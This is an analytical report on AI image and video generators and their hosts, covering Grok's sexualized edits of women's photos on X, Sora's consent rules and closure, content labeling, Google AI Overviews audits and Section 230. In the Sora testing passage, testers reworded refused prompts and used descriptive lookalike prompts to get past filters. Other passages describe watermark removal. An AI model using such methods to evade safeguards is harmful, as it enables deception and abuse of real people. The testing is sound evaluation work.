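Nudify apps existed for years before Grok, though Reuters describes them as largely confined to niche websites and Telegram channels. The merger may have made nudified images more common and more public, and may have removed someone who would have stopped them.

The timing suggests that joining the companies did not by itself cause the surge in images from @Grok. The account could edit photographs on X from about April 2025, soon after xAI bought the network, but the surge came eight months later. @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million over the next nine days.

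The Center for Countering Digital Hate links the surge to the Edit Image button, while Conger and colleagues point to Musk's bikini picture. The timing fits the picture better, because the button had been available for about a week when the surge began. The center also did not record which images were made with the button. A company that owns both a generator and a network can promote the generator on the network, and Musk did so to a huge audience.

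Ease of use clearly mattered. Unverified users made nearly four-fifths of the images before the paywall, and the total dropped sharply once making them required a subscription. A free standalone app would also have been easy to use, but it would not have let a stranger create and share an image in one thread.

The evidence is strongest on who saw the images. Only about 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed recognizable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. The altered pictures appeared under these people's own posts, where their friends and followers would see them. The public replies also showed other users what to ask Grok for, as Yukari discovered.

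MrDeepFakes, the site that shut down in 2025, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the Times's estimate, Grok posted that many sexualized images of women in a little over five hours. Comparing the counts understates how serious MrDeepFakes was, since a pornographic video is usually more explicit than a bikini picture, but its videos didn't appear in the replies to a woman's own photograph, as Grok's images could.

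It is harder to say whether an independent host would have helped. xAI told the commissioner that @Grok is in many ways "like any other user account on X". A separate company running X could have suspended an ordinary account that posted thousands of sexualized pictures an hour. The company wouldn't have needed access to Grok's private records, because the requests were in the same public threads as the pictures.

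However, X might not have acted even as a separate company. Marsh argues that the problem of sexual AI images on X extends well beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking whether readers had ever wanted to see "a girl you know without clothes". If X was also lenient toward other companies' nudifiers, some of its failure with Grok was ordinary bad moderation. A host with different rules, such as Reddit, which bans nudify links, would be a better test of how much a host's independence affects moderation.

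The choice of safeguards explains more of the harm from making the images than the merger does. Grok's standalone app, which had no public thread, produced more graphic material than @Grok did. xAI had introduced a "Spicy" mode for adult content in August 2025. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual acts, including deepfakes of politicians. Producing this content did not require a feed, though the conversations may not be typical of all use.

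xAI may also have had a commercial reason to be permissive. In June 2026, Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relayed a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that may be lawful adult material about invented people, but stricter filters would still annoy some of those customers.

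The January restrictions are the best evidence that the company had been able to reduce revealing pictures on X but lacked the incentive. With them, it cut the share of such pictures by more than four-fifths in about two weeks, without selling either business. At the time, several governments were threatening the company, some were blocking Grok, and campaigners were pressing Apple and Google to remove its apps, so we can't tell from the counts whose pressure worked.

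The measurements do show where outside pressure worked. xAI tightened the @Grok version most, and anyone could see and count what it posted. In the standalone app, where outsiders see little beyond the links that users choose to share, sexual images of real women were still turning up in June. Posting the images publicly made them far worse for the women pictured, but it also gave outsiders the evidence they needed to press the company.

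## AI video and image features at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025, three months before the surge of pictures of digitally undressed people on X. Like Grok, the app let people make realistic images of one another and publish them on the same service. But OpenAI launched it with a consent rule, and Grok had nothing similar.

### Consent rules in the Sora app

To appear in Sora videos, a user gave the app their face and voice to create what OpenAI first called a "cameo" and later a "character". Only the user could decide who else could use their character, and they could withdraw permission at any time, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). They could also see and delete any video that featured it, including other people's unpublished drafts. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) adds that the app notified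 users when someone used their cameo.

This gave the person in the picture a chance to intervene before publication. When different companies handle generation and distribution, that person usually finds out only after a host has published the picture. OpenAI could remove this check whenever it chose.

OpenAI also had rules to protect people who had never made a character, and it tried to block depictions of public figures. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes launch restrictions on uploading videos and photographs of realistic-looking people, so a stranger could not easily start from a woman's photo as Grok's users did.

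OpenAI later relaxed the restriction on photographs. By 23 March 2026, when it published *Creating with Sora safely*, users could upload pictures of friends and family after attesting that those people had agreed. OpenAI said it filtered videos made from these pictures more strictly than videos with characters, but its promise that people could see and delete videos of themselves covered only videos with characters.

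OpenAI also ran two filters. One checked prompts, video frames and audio transcripts while a user was making a video. The other scanned the feed and, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2*, used stricter thresholds. This resembles the earlier example of a generator and a host, except that one company set the miss rates of both filters.

### Copyright and the Disney license

OpenAI was much less careful with cartoon characters than with faces. NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, found an enormous number of videos with brands and copyrighted characters, including one of Ronald McDonald fleeing the police in a hamburger car. OpenAI told NPR that it knew about the videos and felt that allowing them gave users more freedom. Meanwhile, Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios were warning clients to opt out and that legal experts predicted lawsuits.

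OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon changed the policy. In *Sora update #1*, he promised rights holders control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to refuse all use of a character. He said many of them were excited about "interactive fan fiction", and he offered to share revenue with those who took part. He also admitted OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation", because people were making far more videos than expected, often for very small audiences.

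Altman cited feedback rather than a court order. The studios could afford to sue, and they owned characters that OpenAI wanted. A private person in a photograph rarely has either kind of influence.

Disney later licensed more than 200 characters for AI video and agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. The deal ended along with the Sora app, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that no money had changed hands.

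### Tests of Sora's filters

In October 2025, Rubinson and Chomnalez tested Sora for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online (*OpenAI's Sora*, 2025). They took the 20 most recent false claims in its database, leaving out six about named public officials, and typed each one into Sora as a plain statement. If Sora refused, they reworded the prompt up to twice. They got a convincing video for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first try. Most looked like news broadcasts.

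With only 20 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The figure also measures how often Sora complied with such requests, not how often users made them. But the result is hard to dismiss, because the testers needed no special skill and each video took minutes.

The protection for public figures worked better. Sora blocked prompts that named Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October a request for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a lookalike. The same wording failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, so OpenAI may have fixed this by then. Similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed.

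NPR also got short videos on topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI's policies forbid. The videos contained errors that made them useless as instructions, and NPR never shared them.

For *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, the campaign group Ekō opened teen accounts and generated videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm. The app also recommended antisemitic and violent videos to these accounts, so harmful material got past the stricter second filter too. Ekō was campaigning against the product, and its examples don't show how common such videos were. Nobody seems to have sampled Sora's feed as researchers later sampled Grok's pictures, so we can't compare how much harm the two products did.

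### Why OpenAI closed the app

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for outside developers who used the model.

In a statement about shutting down Sora, OpenAI cited growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Sora's researchers would continue working on simulations of the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that all the leading AI companies are short of processing power and that OpenAI is favoring products for businesses. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI was shifting toward more profitable work.

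Estimates of Sora's running costs differ by a factor of 15. *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale* (Barrington and Farid, 2026) puts the cost of generating videos at $15 million a day, which would be about $5.5 billion a year. PixelMind AI's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on Sora*, a much weaker source, puts the cost of running the app at roughly $1 million a day. Neither source explains its calculation, and the figures may cover different months.

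The business problem is the same whichever figure is right. An ordinary social network gets its videos from users for free, while OpenAI paid to generate every one of its own, including those hardly anyone watched.

Interest had also faded. The app reached a million downloads in five days, faster than ChatGPT, and topped Apple's App Store. By January downloads had fallen 45%, a TechCrunch figure that Axios repeats. Downloads measure only new installations, but Barrington and Farid, digital forensics researchers at Berkeley, say that use was also dropping by millions month after month.

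They think legal exposure was a third reason. A law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts might not protect a company that made the videos itself. OpenAI did not mention this, and its last changes to Sora suggest otherwise. According to TechInformed, OpenAI added longer videos for developers on 12 March and an editor on 19 March. The page allowing photographs of real people appeared the day before OpenAI announced the closure. A company leaving the business for fear of lawsuits would be unlikely to expand its riskiest feature, though the product team may not have known about the closure.

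Cost and weak demand therefore best explain why OpenAI closed the Sora app. The studios got OpenAI to change Sora's copyright policy, but there is little sign that any outsider forced the closure, so it is poor evidence of governance leverage.

### Meta's video feed and its withdrawn image tool

Meta launched Vibes with help from other companies' models. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said at the time that Meta was partnering with Midjourney and Black Forest Labs for the early version while it developed its own models. Vibes therefore only partly merged generation and distribution at that stage, because the two outside firms could in principle have set conditions or left. Barrington and Farid call the reception of Vibes "lackluster".

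Meta's closest equivalent to @Grok came in July 2026, when an Instagram tool let users generate images by tagging a public account (Miller, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*, 10 July 2026). Meta withdrew the tool and said it had "missed the mark". It had lasted a week, according to Stan (2026) in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.

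Public criticism appears to have been enough to make Meta drop the feature, even though there was no separate host to refuse the pictures. Meta also had little to lose, because few people could yet have come to rely on the feature. Stopping Grok's sexual images, by contrast, meant disappointing what may have been a large share of its users. Meta's quick withdrawal therefore shows that a merged company can respond to public exposure when it has little to lose, but it is weaker evidence of how a company would respond once a feature has become popular.

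### The Oversight Board and AI labels

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, gives outsiders another way to influence the company. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter. Someone had looped a moment of it to suggest inappropriate touching. Meta's automated system dismissed a report about the video, a human reviewer agreed, and the case went to the Board on appeal.

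The Board also agreed that the video broke no rule, because Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only changes made with AI, and this video was edited without it. In February 2024, the Board recommended that Meta label misleading altered media instead of removing it. Meta began labeling a wider range of AI content that May, according to its *Labeling AI Content* (2025).

The Board upheld Meta's decision but still helped to change the policy through a recommendation, which Meta could adopt in its own way. Meta labeled content that it detected as AI-made or that users disclosed as such, so a video edited by hand, like the one of Biden, would still not necessarily get a label.

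Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than a trillion times that the labels appeared on screen on Instagram. Users tapped or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times, or roughly once in 17,000 views. A label can inform someone who never taps it, but the low rate matters more for content that was only modified with AI. According to Meta's help page from spring 2026, such posts carry no label on the post itself, and viewers have to open a menu to find the information.

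### How a video carries proof of its origin

Once a Sora video left the app, other companies could check it, but they first had to recognize it. The main industry standard for this is Content Credentials, run by a coalition called C2PA whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta. It works as follows:

1. The generator writes a short record into the video file. In a Sora video, the record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".
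2. The company adds a cryptographic signature. Anyone who alters the record breaks the signature, which makes tampering visible, but anyone can delete both.
3. Somebody uploads the file. The host can read the record and check the signature. Hosts usually make a compressed copy for their own service, and the record disappears unless they carry it over.
4. The host decides whether to show viewers a label and whether to let them open the record.

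A watermark is part of the picture, so it survives when the metadata disappears. Sora's visible watermark was a moving logo. Within a week of the app's release, people were posting removal instructions on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025). Rubinson and Chomnalez removed the logo with a free online tool in about four minutes, leaving some blur.

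Invisible watermarks alter an image in ways that only a detector can find. OpenAI had a detector for Sora videos and search tools that could trace a video back to the app, but it kept them for internal use. Other hosts had to rely on signals that users could remove. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found detectors for only six of 13 AI companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

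The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports a test in which OpenAI's chatbot failed to recognize 92% of the company's own Sora videos as AI-generated. That figure apparently covers videos without the visible watermark. With the watermark intact, ChatGPT missed 7.5%.

### What other platforms do with the signals

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a simple test of steps 3 and 4. Its journalists made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight large platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers, who had to open the video's description to see the note "Altered or synthetic content".

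Indicator's audits are a better measure of how often platforms label AI content than a test with one video. In autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labeled 169 of them. TikTok labeled content made with its own tool but no videos made with other companies' tools. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

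Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported the totals in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains which companies' output each platform recognized.

| Platform | Share labeled, March 2026 | Whose output it recognized |
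|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of OpenAI's and Google's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's |

Mismatched formats explain much of this. OpenAI and Google used different versions of Content Credentials, while Meta's tool used an older photo metadata format that the IPTC maintains. Instagram seemed to read the older format but not Content Credentials, and LinkedIn did the reverse.

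LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognized two companies' output and scored 67%, which suggests that OpenAI, Google and Meta each supplied about a third of the files. YouTube labeled all of OpenAI's files and apparently none of Meta's, so it would have had to label about half of Google's to reach 50%. If so, YouTube labeled OpenAI's files more reliably than those of its own parent company, and common ownership had not produced reliable labeling.

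Independent hosts did provide a second checkpoint, and LinkedIn's example shows that it can work. But a host that relies on the generator's metadata can't catch a file if the generator never added any, so the two companies' errors are strongly correlated, in the sense used in the earlier example. The Post found in 2025 that the version of Sora for developers added neither a watermark nor Content Credentials. If OpenAI never changed that, hosts had more difficulty recognizing the videos that developers could still make after the app closed than the ones the app had produced.

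Identifying a video as AI-generated doesn't stop it from spreading either. Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three fake Sora videos of police pepper-spraying protesters that spread with the watermark still visible. The videos drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many viewers seemed to believe they were real.

Most platforms have at least some rules they could apply to such videos. Gao and colleagues, whose survey of 40 platforms predates the Sora app, sorted the published measures into six groups:

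- applying existing content rules to AI material
- disclosing or labeling it
- adding restrictions specific to AI
- limiting what people can earn from it
- putting safeguards on the platform's own AI tools
- helping users understand AI content and control how much they see

The first two were the most common, and they are the only ones that an outside host can apply to a Sora video, whoever made it. Safeguards on a platform's own tools don't affect videos made elsewhere. The survey covers only published policies, so the audits are a better guide to how much of this checking happens.

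### Meta's limits on unlabeled AI content

On 2 December 2026 Meta increased the penalty for breaking its AI labeling rule. If Meta detects a realistic AI image, video or recording without the required label, it can stop recommending the post, which may then reach only the account's existing followers. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) notes that the rule previously covered video and audio but not still images. Cartoons and minor edits remain exempt, and accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether.

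A creator can restore a post's reach by adding the AI label or winning a review. Lacsina explains in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* that the label itself does not reduce reach. Meta admits that it can't identify everything made with AI, and its systems may also flag real photographs.

Meta had taken a narrower step in August, when it began demoting AI-generated influencers whose accounts weren't clearly labeled. *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* (Bell, 2026) points out that Meta was leaving other kinds of AI "slop" alone.

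Instagram says the December rule responds to people wanting to know whether realistic content came from AI, as quoted in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). Instagram had other reasons to act. An EU duty to label AI content took effect on 2 August, and *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Meta's repeated failure to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. The timing doesn't show which reason mattered most, and a label would not remedy the abuse videos.

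The rule covers realistic content made with any company's tools, but Meta's users can comply more easily because Meta says content made with its tools "may be automatically labeled". People who use another company's generator may have to disclose it themselves. Because labels don't reduce a video's reach, Meta can still recommend as much of its own AI video as it likes under the rule.

Detection could favor either company. If Instagram still reads only the older metadata, it will detect Meta's pictures more often than OpenAI's, and an unlabeled OpenAI picture may keep its reach because nobody identified it as AI-generated. Lack of technical ability would be a weak excuse for Meta, since Social Media Today reports that it already uses C2PA data to identify ads made with other companies' AI tools.

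Indicator's audits are nearly the matched-picture test that would show whether a merged company favors its own model. If Meta's tool supplied a third of the 105 files posted to Instagram in March, and all 15 labels went to those files, Instagram labeled about 43% of the files from Meta's tool and none from its competitors'. But the audits measured labels before the December rule, so they don't show whether the new penalty applies equally to every company's pictures.

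## Studies of search engines that write their own answers

Google puts its AI-written answers at the top of the page, where users can see them, whereas a social network can favor its owner's AI content without anyone noticing. For most of its history, Google's search engine gave people a ranked list of links to publishers, which had their own editors and were legally responsible for what they published. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, short answers that appear above the links. In AI Mode, a newer form of search, users converse with Google's Gemini model.

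Google produces an AI Overview in four steps:

1. Google's crawler, a program that visits websites, copies publishers' pages. In spring 2026 a publisher could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only with settings that also affected its ordinary search listing.
2. When somebody types a query, Google's system decides whether to show an Overview. Google says it holds back on sensitive or fast-changing subjects, but it doesn't publish the criteria.
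3. A version of Gemini retrieves relevant pages and writes an answer based on them, a technique called grounding.
4. Google adds links to its sources and puts the answer above the ordinary results.

An editor may have checked the original page, but nobody outside Google sees the new sentences from the third step before the reader does. Google's ranking system used to rank pages written by other companies, and it can't be an outside check on Google's own text. The only outside check left is the reader, who can follow the links and compare the answer with the original pages.

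How often people see an Overview depends on what they ask. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries from the United States over 40 days that spring. They got an Overview for 13.7% of all queries, 65% of those phrased as questions, and 7.5% of those about politics.

### How often readers follow the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data that 900 American adults agreed to share. The data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI Overview and in 15% of those without one. They clicked a source inside the Overview in about 1% of searches that had one.

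*Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) reports that Google disputed Pew's method and set of queries. The comparison is difficult because Overviews appear mostly on questions, and someone who wants a quick fact may not click on anything, with or without an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) applied regression analysis to a month of browsing by a panel of 900 Americans, apparently the same panel as Pew's. It also linked Overviews to fewer clicks, and to people ending their browsing sessions more often, but a regression can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured.

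Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) avoids this problem by using an experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension for two weeks. A random group saw Google as usual. For another group, the extension removed each AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, against 0.61 for people who didn't. The Overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38%, and made searches with no click 33% more common. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked equally often, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference.

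These participants triggered an Overview in about 42% of their searches. Publishers lost an average of 0.23 clicks in each of those searches, or roughly one visit for every ten searches overall.

Google has made two claims in reply to findings like these. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that Overviews were "driving over 10% more queries" of the types that show them, which could make up for some of the lost clicks. The company has also said that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. The experiment supports neither claim. The two groups searched equally often, and Agarwal and Sen report in an article for ProMarket that both groups stayed on publishers' sites for about the same length of time. People without Overviews also did not find it harder to get information. However, all the participants used desktop computers and came from a site for paid research volunteers, and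 two weeks may be too short for search habits to change.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimate in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* that Overviews also reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. They used Wikipedia's public traffic records for December 2023 to December 2024 to compare these articles with versions in other languages, whose readers were presumably not yet getting Overviews.

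Some larger figures people quote also reflect other causes. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* mentions that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews didn't exist for about two of those three years.

### Whether the answers match their sources

Because few readers check an Overview against its sources, researchers have done so. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. Overviews appeared for 84% of the queries, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. Two larger audits followed in 2026, one by Xu and colleagues and the other, *Does the Citation Matter?*, by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues.

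| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 16 to 18 September 2026 |
| Questions | 55,393 trending queries, about half on sports | 3,611 health questions from a test for chatbots |
| Share with an Overview | 13.7% | 96.4% |
| What they checked | 98,020 claims | 12,175 statements with citations |
| Share that the cited pages did not support | 11% | About 43% |

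The subject of health doesn't explain the large gap between the two rates of unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues found that 95% of health claims matched their sources, the highest share of any category, although only 74 of their Overviews were about health. The difficulty of the questions probably matters more, since trending queries are short, while the other study's health questions averaged 44 words and often described a whole situation.

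The two groups also used different software to judge support. Agnoli and colleagues found that theirs was stricter than human checkers. Correcting for this gives a plausible range of about 31% to 55%. Xu and colleagues couldn't read social media pages that the Overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the 11% would fall to about 5%.

An unsupported statement may still be true. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its sources recommended. To check whether the Overviews' advice was sound, Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade them against checklists that physicians had written for each question.

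When a checklist included a general test for factual errors, 93% of Overviews passed. In emergencies, 95% directed people to care with suitable urgency. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22% of Overviews made at least one of them. Overviews lost most of their accuracy points by leaving out information.

The accuracy and completeness of an Overview's advice were unrelated to whether its statements matched its sources, and Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Gemini may write largely from what it learned in training, or it may find citations to fit an answer it has already written. Either way, a reader who clicks a link and finds matching text learns little about whether the advice is right. Even when an answer cites a page that a hospital's editors worked on, it may not be as accurate or complete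 as that page.

Google says Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might" because they rely on top web results. But in the audit by Xu and colleagues, 30% of the websites that Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

### British and European competition cases

Britain has gone furthest in regulating these answers. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, gave Google "strategic market status". This lets the CMA write rules specifically for Google, which handles more than 90% of general searches in Britain, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026).

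The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued the first such rule on 3 June 2026. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) orders Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI answers and from AI training, and forbids it from ranking them lower in ordinary search for doing so. Google must also attribute what it uses clearly and accurately, and tell publishers how often people see and click their content in AI features. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and another three months to add controls for individual pages, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The rule covers answers shown to users in the UK, but Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026).

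A second rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed two weeks later. It requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. A third rule, on user choice, was still undecided on 5 November, as Wraight (2026) reports in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*.

The European Commission opened an antitrust case in December 2025 over Google's use of publishers' content in its AI answers. It has since asked publishers whether Google's new opt-out is useful to them, with replies due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). In October five French publisher groups added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. A fine could reach 10% of Google's worldwide revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint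 from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A French press association has also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay publishers (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

In a separate ruling, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the European Commission found that Google broke the Digital Markets Act by ranking its own services, such as shopping comparison and flight search, above rivals'. The Commission fined Google €460 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, the finding does not cover Google's AI answers, called AI Overviews, even though they also appear above other companies' links.

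### What publishers gain from a right to withhold

The CMA's rule lets a publisher withhold its content from Google's AI answers, but the publisher can't inspect an answer or stop Google from showing it. If a medical site withdraws its page on head injuries, Google can write about head injuries from other pages. The rule doesn't require Google to remove text its models have already learned from, and Google may still use open-source datasets that contain the withdrawn pages. Google's answer about head injuries might hardly change, since Overviews without citations were no less accurate than the rest.

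Withholding pages doesn't bring back many readers either. People clicked more in the experiment because the whole Overview disappeared, and one publisher's refusal doesn't remove it. Agarwal and Sen expect publishers to get little traffic from these searches whether or not they opt out. A publisher that opts out also loses any clicks on its citations, though citations received only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data.

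The right to withhold is mainly a bargaining tool, and the CMA says it will help news organizations negotiate deals with Google. Its strength depends on how much Google would lose without a particular publisher. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, USA Today was the most-cited news publisher, with 2.8% of citations, while Google's own YouTube had 5.5%. Google could probably replace any one newspaper, though not all of them at once. A joint withdrawal would give publishers more power, but the public might get worse answers while it lasted.

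Publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are too prominent for them to leave in practice, and some wanted the regulator to set fair payment terms sooner. The CMA replied that it would monitor whether publishers could get fair payment and take further measures if needed.

The control over individual pages comes closest to a checkpoint. A publisher that finds Google misquoting one article could withdraw that article and leave the rest. But readers will already have seen the mistake by the time somebody notices it, and withdrawing the page doesn't correct the answer. Google argued that such withdrawals might not fix systematic problems.

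Two other proposals would have given outsiders more influence over accuracy. In its draft guidance, the CMA expected Google to measure and report how factual its answers were. It dropped this expectation from the final version, partly because Google's competitors would not have to publish such figures. The CMA also rejected a formal complaints procedure for misattributed content because it thought Google might have to handle complaints from a large share of several billion websites. Google must still explain how it checks facts and how publishers can report attribution errors. Google cites the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its answers as a way to learn about mistakes. The CMA accepted that these are useful but noted that publishers can't see the feedback.

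### The case for one accountable author

Many websites are unreliable, and no regulator can correct thousands of them. But Google can change an answer for everyone or stop showing Overviews on a subject, much as the owner of an image generator can change what it will draw. Google also seems to choose the sources for Overviews with some care. Xu and colleagues found that 14% of Overview citations led to social media and similar sites, compared with 50% of links on the first page of results. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, while those on the first page averaged 0.61.

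Most of this advantage disappears near the top of the page, where people are most likely to click. The first link scored 0.78, slightly higher than the sites Overviews cited for the same queries, and the first three links together also scored higher. Agnoli and colleagues found a similar small difference on health questions. The top five results included more government and academic sites, while Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD. Google was already keeping many unreliable sites away from readers by ranking them lower.

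Errors in generated answers may also be hard to correct. A mistake on a website stays at one address, where a critic can point to it, but Gemini may write a different answer the next time someone asks. Google therefore can't simply edit a sentence, and a complainant may be unable to reproduce the error. Readers also lose the warning they would get from seeing sources disagree. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one source dated a film to 2023 and another to 2024, but the Overview gave only 2024.

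A single author is easier to correct only if somebody outside the company can find its errors and require it to fix them. Researchers can find errors, at some expense, but the British rule doesn't let publishers or readers require corrections. People who say an AI answer defamed them have gone to court instead. None of these audits measured how long Google took to correct errors reported to it. Doing so would be a fairly cheap way to test whether a single author is easier to correct, especially if researchers did the same with ordinary websites.

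## Court rulings on companies that both write and publish

A newspaper that prints a false accusation can be liable for it along with the writer, because its editors chose to run it. A newsstand that sells the paper is a distributor, and is normally liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the accusation. American judges applied this distinction when people began suing online services.

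In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor of Rumorville, a gossip newsletter that an outside company wrote and uploaded without CompuServe reviewing it first. In 1995 a New York state judge treated Prodigy as a publisher after an anonymous subscriber used one of its message boards to accuse the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy screened its boards for offensive posts, and the judge regarded that as editorial control.

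Before Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, an online service that tried to keep its message boards clean risked more liability than one that ignored them. Congress wanted to remove this "perverse incentive", according to *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". In 1997 another appeals court held that this protects a service even after someone has told it about a false post, which largely ended distributor liability online. The law makes exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and some sex-trafficking claims.

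CompuServe and Prodigy had not written the statements that led to the lawsuits. Section 230 does not protect authors, so a merged company's protection depends on whether it counts as an author of its model's output.

### Who created an altered picture

The statute treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information as a creator. The same item can have several creators, so a user's responsibility for it doesn't by itself rule out the service's.

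The leading test comes from a 2008 ruling by the same western appeals court on Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings people saw. The court held that the site had partly created this material because it had contributed materially to the alleged housing discrimination. The site kept its protection for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked. Under this test, a service can offer people neutral tools without becoming a creator of what they make.

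Suppose the stranger alters the woman's photograph with an outside nudify app and uploads the result to X. X contributed nothing to the picture, so Section 230 blocks most civil claims against it, even if X is slow to remove it. The legal news service MLex reports a typical result in *TikTok, Google get US case over content moderation decisions dismissed* (2025). The plaintiffs said TikTok and Google had inadequate systems for reporting harmful content and had misrepresented how they removed it. A judge held that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the claims.

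If the stranger asks Grok for the picture instead, he supplies an ordinary photograph and a request, and Grok adds the nudity. That looks like a material contribution, since the nudity makes the picture unlawful. The company can reply that Grok is a neutral tool that follows instructions. This reply is stronger when a user types a false accusation and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar than when a user asks an innocent question and the chatbot invents a crime, because in the first case the user supplied the harmful part. The altered photograph falls between these cases, because the stranger chose the victim and the act but could not have made the image himself.

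Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't cover what a generative AI model composes. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. These remarks may influence judges but don't bind them.

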